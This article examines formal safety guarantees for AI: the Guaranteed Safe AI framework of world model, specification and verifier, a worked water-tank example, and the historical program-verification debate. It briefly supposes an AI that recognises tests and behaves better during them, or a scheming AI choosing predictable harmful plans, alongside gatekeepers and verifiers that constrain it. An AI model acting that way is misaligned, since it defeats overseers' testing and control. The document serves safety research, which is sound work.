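# World-model assumptions in formal guarantees for AI safety

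## What a formal safety guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system meets a written requirement in a mathematical model of its surroundings. Chip makers and software companies have long used such proofs to rule out whole classes of faults, and some AI researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to do the same. The proof holds without exception in the model, but its value in practice depends on how the model relates to the world. Researchers disagree about how serious a limitation this is.

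### Proof in place of testing

Formal verification aims to cover every input to a system, or every way a program can run, in a single argument, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the basic claim as $M \models P$, read "M satisfies P", where M is a program or an abstract description of a system and P is a property stated in logic. For example, M might be a program whose parts take turns using the same data, and P the statement that the parts never block one another permanently. A successful proof shows that P holds for every run. A failed attempt can produce a counterexample, which is an input or run that violates P. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon have used formal verification.

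*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a range of methods for proving that a system has a given property. They include deducing the property from a logical description of the system, and model checking, in which a program works out all the possible executions of a model and checks the property against them. With any of these methods, the proof can only be about a formal description of a system, such as a robot, and not about the physical system itself.

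Most systems also depend on their surroundings. A device driver, for instance, works only if the operating system behaves in certain ways. Engineers therefore often add a description of the environment, E, and prove $E, M \models P$. Wing's reason for writing E down is that it makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the same arrangement as a procedure that takes a system model, an environment model and a property, and returns yes or no.

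### World model, specification and verifier

Wing and Seshia later joined fifteen other researchers to propose this arrangement for AI in general. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), names three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, or how probable the unacceptable ones may be. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design", which includes work on world models, among its research areas.

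A water tank is enough to show how the parts fit together. The tank has room for 100 litres and currently holds 50. An AI controls a valve through which it can add at most 0.5 litres a minute. Rain falls into the tank as well, and the world model has it adding between 0 and 2 litres a minute. The safety specification requires that the level not pass 100 litres in the next 20 minutes. There are endlessly many combinations of valve settings and rainfall, but extra water never lowers the level, so the verifier needs only the worst one:

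$$50 + 20 \times (0.5 + 2) = 100$$

The water can reach the rim but cannot pass it, so the proof succeeds. It would succeed for any AI behind that valve, even a hostile one, because the calculation uses only the valve's limit. Dalrymple and colleagues intend this generality. Their framework sets no condition on how developers produced the AI, and the AI can remain impossible to interpret.

Now suppose that real rain can reach 3 litres a minute. At that rate, the tank would need to hold 50 + 20 × 3.5 = 120 litres, which is more than its capacity, so it overflows after a little over 14 minutes. The proof is still valid, because it established a *conditional guarantee*, a proved statement of the form "if the world behaves as modelled, the specification holds". Heavy rain makes the "if" part false but doesn't affect the inference.

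The gap between the modelled 2 litres and the real 3 is a *model error*, meaning a difference between the world model and the world that could change whether the specification holds. Leaving out the colour of the tank is not a model error, because colour does not affect overflow. Leaving out leaks is not one for this specification either, since a leak only lowers the level, but it would become one if the owner also needed at least 50 litres to remain in the tank.

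*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a full machine-supported proof for a similar tank. Its controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the flow in or out. It may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. At most ε seconds pass before the next measurement, so the level rises by at most m − x and stays at or below m. The same reasoning covers every later round. The theorem is again conditional. If the level starts between 0 and m, every run of the model keeps it there. The model assumes that the water responds exactly to the chosen flow, ignoring disturbances in the pipes. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" when a real system does not fit its model.

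### The definition in symbols

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the formal version. Let A be the set of possible actions, S the set of states of the world, and O the set of observations the AI can receive. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X and 𝒫(X) is the set of subsets of X. I is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, Π is the set of policies, and 𝓜 is the set of world models.

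- A policy $\pi : (O \times A)^{*} \times O \to \Delta(A)$ is the AI's rule for acting. It takes the full history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$ takes the present state and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A safety specification $\psi : \Pi \times \mathcal{M} \to I$ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
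- A verifier $V_\psi : \Pi \times \mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{P}(I)$ is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number. Its answer is a set, so it can be a range such as "between 0.999 and 1".

A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ in which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls within some permissible set. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide what risk it accepts through collective deliberation.

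In the tank example, one step is one minute and the state s is the number of litres in the tank. The set m(s, a) contains one distribution for each rainfall r from 0 to 2, which puts all its probability on the new level s + a + r. The specification ψ equals 1 if no sequence of rainfalls takes the level from 50 to above 100 within 20 steps, and 0 otherwise. The verifier returns {1}.

The odd-looking feature here is that the model returns a *set* of distributions. A single distribution would oblige the designer to state how likely each rainfall is. The tank model lists the possible rainfalls and gives them no probabilities, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. (The definition also allows sets of less trivial distributions, known as credal sets, and it allows a single distribution where the designer has good grounds for one.)

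Suppose the tank had room for only 90 litres. Under the nondeterministic model, a designer could not prove that the tank won't overflow, since the water could still reach 100 litres. The designer could instead assume that each minute's rain is a fresh random draw, with every value from 0 to 2 equally likely. With the valve fully open, the chance of overflow within 20 minutes is then below one in 10,000. But if the rain falls at one steady rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance is one in four. Both probabilistic models have the same range and average rainfall. They differ only in their assumption about how one minute's rain relates to the next, which the nondeterministic model does not require.

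The tuple does not include the real tank or the real rain. The verifier takes a policy and a model as input, and its result is about those two.

### Outputs and outcomes

Some specifications can be proved about the AI alone, without a world model. "The AI never asks for more than 0.5 litres a minute" concerns only the AI's output, so an engineer can guarantee it by analysing the program or by placing a hard limit after it. Even this guarantee assumes, among other things, that the hardware runs the program as written. Proving "The tank never overflows" requires a world model, because overflow also depends on things outside the program, such as rain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while people often care about relations between inputs and *outcomes*.

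*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes the standard form of an output proof for neural networks. The engineer specifies a condition on the inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier then searches for an input that meets the condition and produces a forbidden output. If none exists, the network never produces a forbidden output on inputs that meet the condition. Existing tools can do this only for networks far smaller than foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's leading AI systems.

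Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much a specification of a network's outputs can differ from a specification of the whole system's safety. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have studied neural networks that stand in for an early version of it. A typical output property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) points out that satisfying such properties does not prove safety, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the command. Its analysis therefore included the aircraft's motion, and it found the neural network version unsafe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had also held that a safety guarantee must include the dynamics of the whole system.

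In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says that a requirement must follow logically from the machine's specification *together with* a set of assertions about the environment. His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the software controls only a motor switch and reads only some sensors. Showing that the software meets the requirement therefore takes facts about the building: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch low, which is good enough. If wear let the car coast for 12 inches, the same software would leave passengers with a step of nearly four inches.

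### When a proof carries over to the world

A guarantee carries over from a model to the world if the model allows everything the world can do, even if the model is otherwise inaccurate. The verifier has shown that every behaviour in the model meets the specification, so if the model includes every real behaviour, the real ones meet it too. Such a model is called a *sound over-approximation*, and it usually allows more than the world can do. If real rain never exceeds 1.5 litres a minute, the tank model is a sound over-approximation, even though it would be useless for forecasting rain.

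The word "sound" has a different meaning when applied to verifiers. A sound verifier never approves a system that violates the specification *in the model*, and when it reports a bound on the probability of failure, the true probability in the model is no higher. A guarantee about the world also requires a link from the model to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues include that link in their definition, where they say the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate it conservatively. The verifier cannot check this condition because the world is not one of its inputs. Someone has to establish it by measurement, physical theory or judgement.

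An overly cautious model can produce false alarms. A designer worried about heavy rain could widen the modelled range to 3 litres a minute. Verification would then fail, with 20 minutes of rain at that rate as the counterexample. A better AI could not change this result, because rain alone would bring the level to 110 even with the valve shut. If real rain stays below 2 litres a minute, the alarm is false. Seshia and colleagues report that such over-approximation has usually been acceptable for targets such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice, and they doubt that anyone could even list all the relevant variables.

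Current work on systems that steer by camera also gives conditional guarantees, as in the tank example. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) defines a system as safe if, for every environmental condition in a stated set, it reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. No formula describes what a camera will see, so a learned image generator takes the camera's place in the analysis. The guarantee therefore also depends on the generator's images covering what the real camera would deliver.

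### Three ways to fail

The tank can overflow, or fail in some other way, even after a verifier has approved it. The error may be in the proof, the specification or the model, and each needs a different remedy.

A wrong proof contains a mistake in reasoning. For example, someone might multiply by 15 minutes where the specification has 20, get a maximum of 87.5 litres and approve a 90-litre tank. Software can catch almost all such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program that checks finished proofs can be a few hundred lines long, so people can inspect the checker even when the proof is too long to read. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a method that learns the rules of an unfamiliar environment by interacting with it, writes them in the proof language Lean, and proves which situations are reachable. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the learned rules,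 but only further interaction can test whether those rules are right.

A specification can be wrong even when the reasoning and the model are both faultless, because the property proved is not the one people needed. The tank proof covers only 20 minutes. If the owner goes away for the night, the model allows the level to reach 102.5 litres one minute after the guarantee ends. The terms in a specification may also not mean what readers think they mean. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. According to Jackson, the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. The tank proof would have the same problem if "water level" referred to the reading of a float that had stuck.

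A wrong model leaves out something that can happen, such as rain at 3 litres a minute. Mitsch and Platzer list common sources of this error: faulty parts, uncertain sensor readings, disturbed actuators, physics simplified to make the proof manageable, and overly strong assumptions about how others will behave. Wing observes that verification has to assume that both the environment description and the property are correct. A verifier can therefore work perfectly and still miss errors in either one.

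A failure of this last kind occurred in ordinary engineering when an airliner landed at Warsaw in September 1993. A safety feature blocked reverse thrust in flight, where it would be catastrophic, so the aircraft's computer had to determine whether the plane was on the ground. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the plane touched the runway very lightly, and the left landing gear did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers and thrust reversers deployed about nine seconds late, and the aircraft overran the runway, struck an earth bank and burned. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, reports that investigators found the braking software had done exactly what its specification required. The specification's aim of allowing reverse thrust only on the ground was sound, but the specification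 was in a sense wrong, because it relied on the false assumption that a plane on the runway has compressed its landing gear.

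## The case for writing the assumptions down

Any rule for when to allow reverse thrust depends on some belief about how a landing registers on an aircraft's sensors, whether or not an engineer states that belief. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about AI safety in response to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in another way either.

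Testing is one strategy that rests on such beliefs. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its developer may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. Those drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Similarly, testers of a language model assume that the inputs they try resemble the ones users will type. An AI system that could recognise a test and behave better during it would break that assumption. Statistically, such tests assume that all inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, suggests that one could even call this assumption a very simple world model.

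Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, repeats the claim in her reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She adds that unless someone finds a general way to give AI systems the right goals, it is not clear that her approach needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do. Counting assumptions would not settle this, because a single one, such as "use will resemble testing", can fail in many ways.

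Some critics had objected that a model never matches the world exactly. Ammann agrees, but replies that a sound over-approximation is enough for a guarantee. She also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was soft rubber hitting the ball, and modeling it with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. As she notes, nobody has certified a bound on the error of this approximation. The robot is therefore evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee.

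### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it. How hard it would be to build does not affect the ranking. Applied to the water tank, the levels look like this:

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions sit unstated in the training data and the code | A valve controller trained on ten years of records, which works if future rain resembles past rain |
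| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the water level from the valve setting and the weather |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, with probabilities | A system that proposes many theories of rainfall; hydrologists check that it gives enough credence to their own |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | A rainfall model in which hydrologists have checked every equation |
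| 4 | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws | A model of the valve and the water, with a proof that it allows everything physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The AI never asks for more than 0.5 litres a minute", whatever the weather |

Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model. Safety at Level 0 depends on the weather in ways nobody has stated, whereas the Level 5 specification does not mention the weather, so no error about rain can undermine it.

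"Explicit" means different things at different levels of the scale. Engineers can query a Level 1 simulator and measure how often it is wrong, but they can't inspect it to find the assumption about rain. At Level 3, a hydrologist can dispute a specific equation. Most of the benefits claimed for explicit assumptions require something close to Level 3.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists do so for epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect handwritten models to show their assumptions most clearly, but doubt that this approach can work for an AI that deals directly with human users, ecosystems or the world economy. For these cases, they suggest having language models write *probabilistic programs*, which include random draws, and having people audit the result. Another option is to train neural networks to estimate $P(T \mid D)$, the probability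 of a theory T given the data D. This is meant to keep several theories under consideration, because ordinary networks are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so the networks would approximate them and should get closer with more computation.

Level 4 relies on physics being extremely reliable within known limits. Quantum gravity, for example, seems to have no bearing on present AI systems. But the computation needed would be immense, and physical laws alone are not enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous. That also depends on what human cells are like, which people have to learn by observation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes sound abstractions of physical laws as "challenging to construct". A developer could use different levels for different parts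 of a system, such as a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

### What explicit assumptions make possible

Outsiders can challenge an assumption once someone has written it down. In a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann said that opaque systems contain plenty of assumptions too, but that people struggle to state or criticise them. In her reply to critics, she argues that modellers could guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans without simulating a whole body. They could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. A virologist could raise specific objections to this, for instance that some people's cells carry protein variants the check leaves out, but would find far less to challenge in the statement "our testers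 found no problem".

Regulators could also audit written assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that in other safety-critical industries, a developer must state every premise needed to show that a system meets society's risk threshold, and the regulator can reject any of them. They want the same for AI, and they cite bridges in their argument for quantified safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. That history supports good theory more than it supports writing assumptions down, although a theory is hard to improve until someone states it.

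The need for auditing grows as AI takes over the work of proving. Ammann now directs a programme on mathematical guarantees at ARIA, a British government research agency. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as proving scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so people need to examine these with particular care. She wants tools that help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and "hidden assumptions". Apparently, she does not expect a written model to include all of its assumptions explicitly.

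A further benefit is that two rival companies or states could both rely on a proof without trusting each other, because software can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite nuclear treaties as a precedent. Countries ratified several of these treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not turning nuclear activities to military use. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that a computing cluster used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train an AI. The cluster's owner could give that guarantee and keep its trade secrets by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes a statement without revealing the data behind it. The owner would probably have to disclose much more to make an assurance based on testing equally convincing.

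The rivals would still have to agree that the world model is right, since a proof checker cannot establish that. They would also need to know that the proof describes the machine actually in use, for which Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The ARIA programme originally planned to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a *gatekeeper*, a component that lets an AI's output take effect only after the output has passed the verifier. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on that requirement less likely than before.

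Finally, developers could reuse the models. A thorough set of tests is expensive, and developers have to repeat it for each new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners. A world model of a power grid describes the grid, not the AI, so developers can check the next AI against the same model and specification at little extra cost. The saving is smaller if the new AI can do things the old one couldn't. According to Skalse, a world model has to predict the safety-relevant variables well across the range of the AI's possible outputs, and a more capable AI may have a wider range. Reuse would also copy any mistake in the model to every system that relies on it.

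### The argument from dangerous capability

None of this helps if accurate world models are impossible, as they might be if small causes often have large and unpredictable effects. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many of the most worrying scenarios, in which people lose control of an AI, assume that it can devise complicated plans and carry them out reliably. An AI could hardly do that without predicting the effects of its actions, so if AI can become dangerous in this way, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

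This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos rules out useful prediction but who also fears a scheming AI. It is weaker support for the claim that a verifier could have the model it needs. An AI with a harmful aim needs only one plan that works, and it can favour steps whose effects it can predict, while the verifier has to assess whatever plan it receives. A planner can also make up for poor predictions by watching what happens and adjusting, as a driver does when crossing a city without a traffic forecast.

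Defenders of the argument can answer both points by having the verifier reject any plan whose effects it cannot predict. It then needs good predictions only for the plans it approves. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down, so that the verifier never has to predict far ahead. These measures keep the guarantee intact but make the AI less useful, since the verifier may reject many harmless plans. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that causes great harm clumsily, through plans that usually fail. The paper's claim allows for this because it covers "many" scenarios, not all.

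### A model that overseers can read

Even if an accurate world model exists, it may exist only inside the AI, in a form that no person can read. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic gave the example of an AI that writes code. The world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a security flaw that nobody has discovered yet. A cautious verifier that couldn't tell the two apart would have to reject all code. The critic thought that telling them apart probably requires nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. The overseers could try to extract the answer from the AI's internal model, but then they would face the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get an AI to report reliably what it knows.

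Skalse is not optimistic about turning an opaque model into a readable one, but he argues that overseers can build a separate model with help from language models. This model needs to predict only the variables that matter for safety. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Similarly, a specification such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer" may not need a very detailed model.

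The best reply is that the rules of an environment are often much simpler than the skill needed to act well in it. Skalse gives the example of a chess AI whose developer wants to be sure it cannot lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers could play against it, but they might never find a line that beats it. The developer could instead train a second network to model the rules of chess. (People can write these rules down, but Skalse ignores this for the sake of the example.) The developer could then estimate how often this network is wrong about the result of a move, and prove that the chess AI cannot lose within that many moves under the rules the network has learned.

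Both networks would be unreadable, so this is only a Level 1 world model. But the assumption has changed from "our testers thought of everything" to "this network has the rules right", which is much easier to check. Skalse accepts that the network would probably contain some errors and that the chess AI might exploit them. He would also monitor the game and stop the AI if a prediction failed.

Chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules are few and never change. For code, a developer could require the AI to prove that its program has no flaw of a specified kind. The critic of Dalrymple and colleagues agreed that such checks improve safety, but was unsure whether a purpose-built world model could verify any interesting cases that existing tools cannot. Skalse proposed a detailed model of the human body, which might be used to prove whether a newly designed chemical is safe to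 swallow. Nobody had such a model, but he thought AI tools could plausibly produce one fairly soon. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI tools will make such models possible.

Much of that forecast depends on how far AI can help with modelling. Ammann wants narrow AI assistants to help experts write the models, while the experts keep the result readable. She would not fully automate the job, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then end up in the model. The critic expected hand-built models to fail even with vast amounts of AI labour. General-purpose AI has since improved faster than the programme's designers expected. ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the work for this reason, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

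### What the approach leaves out

Chatbots are the clearest exclusion. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because many kinds of facts can affect whether advice turns out to be harmful. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that overseers would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Ammann considers natural language so open-ended that formally specifying safety in it seems intractable.

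Individual people are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and say such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They propose instead to list possible behaviours without probabilities, as the tank model does for rain. This keeps the model readable, but a long list risks the kind of false alarms that Seshia and colleagues predicted for rush-hour traffic. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. It works better where their differences average out, as in a city's demand for electricity. She also wants domains with solid science and little chaos, and names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates.

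Ammann also assumes a limit on AI capability. The systems considered could help people cause large-scale harm, but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI with that ability could act through effects that nobody had known to include in the model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop at which the paper took shape, thinks these exclusions undermine the case. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general to argue that they are urgent. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing water supplies, power grids and software would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber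 hopes to go further. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he proposed starting in domains that people can already model and expanding from there. He thinks chatbots are out of reach only for now.

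## The case that a proof about a model is not a guarantee about the world

Hatfield-Dodds's complaint is about which domains a guarantee could cover. Other sceptics raise a more basic doubt about whether a proof can guarantee anything about a physical system. Computer scientists argued about this throughout the 1980s in a dispute over *program verification*, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification. Much of the present argument about AI repeats that dispute.

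### Programs, models and the moon

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, retell it and use it in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. Nobody would do this for the proof of a program, they said, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They concluded that these proofs could not raise anyone's confidence in software, and they thought fully automatic verification was out of the question.

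The argument that proofs need human readers is weaker now that software checks proofs no person reads. But De Millo and colleagues had other objections that do not depend on readers. People's wishes for a program start out informal and the specification is formal, so somebody has to use judgement to turn one into the other. A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" still does not know within what limits the program will work, or what happens beyond them. De Millo and colleagues feared that such programmers would remove safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had already left out special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. The paper calls this danger the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse its failure will be.

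Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described the problem in terms of world models. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired back. According to Smith, a proof that the warning program was correct would probably not have helped. The program did what it should have done in the designers' model, which did not include the moon.

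Smith pictured a model between a program and the world. Logicians have an exact theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody has one of how models relate to the world. A proof of correctness therefore connects two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, which both depend on the same model. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency", and thought the word "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". Simulations do not connect the model to the world either, because programmers build them from models too.

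Smith thought the same of people, since all reasoning leaves things out. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly claim that every safety strategy rests on beliefs that could be wrong, and they conclude that developers should write those beliefs down. Smith concluded that systems need long experience in their real setting and room to fail, and he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down. One could follow both sets of recommendations, but Smith's precautions would still matter even if the written model were excellent.

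Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, thought this too pessimistic. Engineers can prove statements such as "if the pilot follows the manual, the aircraft does P" or "either the hardware has failed or the system does P", and a broken chip does not make the second statement false. He also argued that if people could see the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. Since people can compare a model aircraft with a real one, they must have some access to the real one, and may sometimes be able to describe it directly.

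Ladkin accepted that nobody can establish precisely whether a missile-warning system's requirements match its users' intentions. His conditional statements are rigorous, but they deal with a doubt by turning it into a condition, which is possible only if someone has thought of that doubt. For example, nobody could have added "or the moon has risen" without first considering the moon.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

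The philosopher James Fetzer went further. In *Program verification* (1988), he denied that verification could ever be a general and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it with certainty.
3. A program running on a computer is a physical process.
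4. People can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
5. Therefore, no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) angrily accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had claimed exactly that. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the dispute, quotes Hoare as saying that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". It also quotes him as saying that, once people have proved the program, compiler and hardware correct, only "the reliability of the electronics" would limit confidence in predictions of the program's results. Hoare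 thus allowed for hardware failure, but whether he also allowed for an incorrect model of the program's surroundings depends on what "given environment" means.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise tried to mediate in the dispute, but he left out the phrase containing "environment" when he quoted Hoare. After a reader complained about the omission, Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the proof is impossible. A proof about the model is possible, but it is only as useful as the model is accurate.

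Other critics thought Fetzer's argument would rule out too much. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young pointed out that a physical logic gate behaves almost exactly like the mathematical function it stands for. They said that anyone who refuses to reason from one to the other because of so small a difference would have to give up physics as well. Barwise agreed that program verification is no worse off than other applied mathematics. People built computers and understand them well, so their models of computers are unusually good.

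Barwise was much less confident about everything around the computer. A correct program carries out the intended algorithm, but a correct *computer system* also does the intended job in the real world, and proving that requires a model of the surroundings and the users. He thought modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users.

The two sides ended up closer than their language suggested. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer wrote that proofs give relative and inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform, and that they should be one method among several. One of his opponents, Charlie Martin, agreed with almost all of it. Another participant, Ralph Johnson, objected to the word "inconclusive". Nothing gives an absolute guarantee, he wrote, and testing certainly does not, but a proof does let people conclude that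 a program has no "dumb coding errors". Nancy Leveson, who had signed the angry letter, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. This is nearly what Smith had said in 1985. (She need not have changed her mind, since the letter denied that anyone claimed more.)

Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, would reduce the confusion by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test the code they assumed to be correct in the proof, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its interface is the one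 they meant to specify.

Fetzer's conclusion seems right, but by itself it is only a weak objection to formal guarantees for AI. It applies equally to a logic gate, where the gap between model and world hardly matters, and to a crowd of users, where the gap could be enormous. A sceptic about these guarantees also has to show that the gap is large in the cases that matter.

### What the Mars lander's proof covered

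Andrew Dickson tried to show this in 2024. He criticized Dalrymple and colleagues, as well as a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that called provably safe systems the only path to controllable general AI. Dickson first pointed out that neither drones nor self-driving cars come with proofs that they cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, he argued, so a few should already exist if they were remotely practical.

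Dickson's best comparison is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify the lander's software. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20% of the total risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

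The 50% figure is an average over decades of missions, so it is a poor estimate of the risk Perseverance faced. Nobody asked PropCheck to cover the landing itself, so the example shows where engineers currently stop, not that they could never go further. But to go further, they would need a model of Mars and the spacecraft, which is the part Dickson doubts.

Dickson also pointed out that even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. The proof about the water tank assumes a starting level of 50 litres. If the gauge reads 5 litres too low, the real level is 55, and 20 minutes of the heaviest permitted inflow would take it to 105, over the rim, even though the rainfall model was exactly right. A human being's present state is far harder to measure. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes)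 of data. Dickson complained that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the difficulty only in a footnote.

### Bounds instead of predictions

Ammann's reply about over-approximation also applies here, because the starting state can be a range, just as rainfall can. The tank's designer could assume a level anywhere between 45 and 55 litres and halve the valve's limit to 0.25 litres a minute. The worst case is then 55 + 20 × 2.25 = 100 litres, so the proof succeeds again, though with a slower valve.

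Omohundro made a related point about models themselves. Simulating a system step by step is only one way to prove something about it. His example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and speed v. The sum of its kinetic and potential energy never changes:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

Since the first term cannot be negative, the weight can never be further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from its resting point. An engineer who knows an upper limit on E can therefore bound the movement forever without knowing where the weight started. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such a simple bound exists for a complex neural network. Omohundro accepted that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that a system stays within set constraints. The spring's bound assumes that nobody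 can push the weight, because a push can increase E beyond the limit the engineer used.

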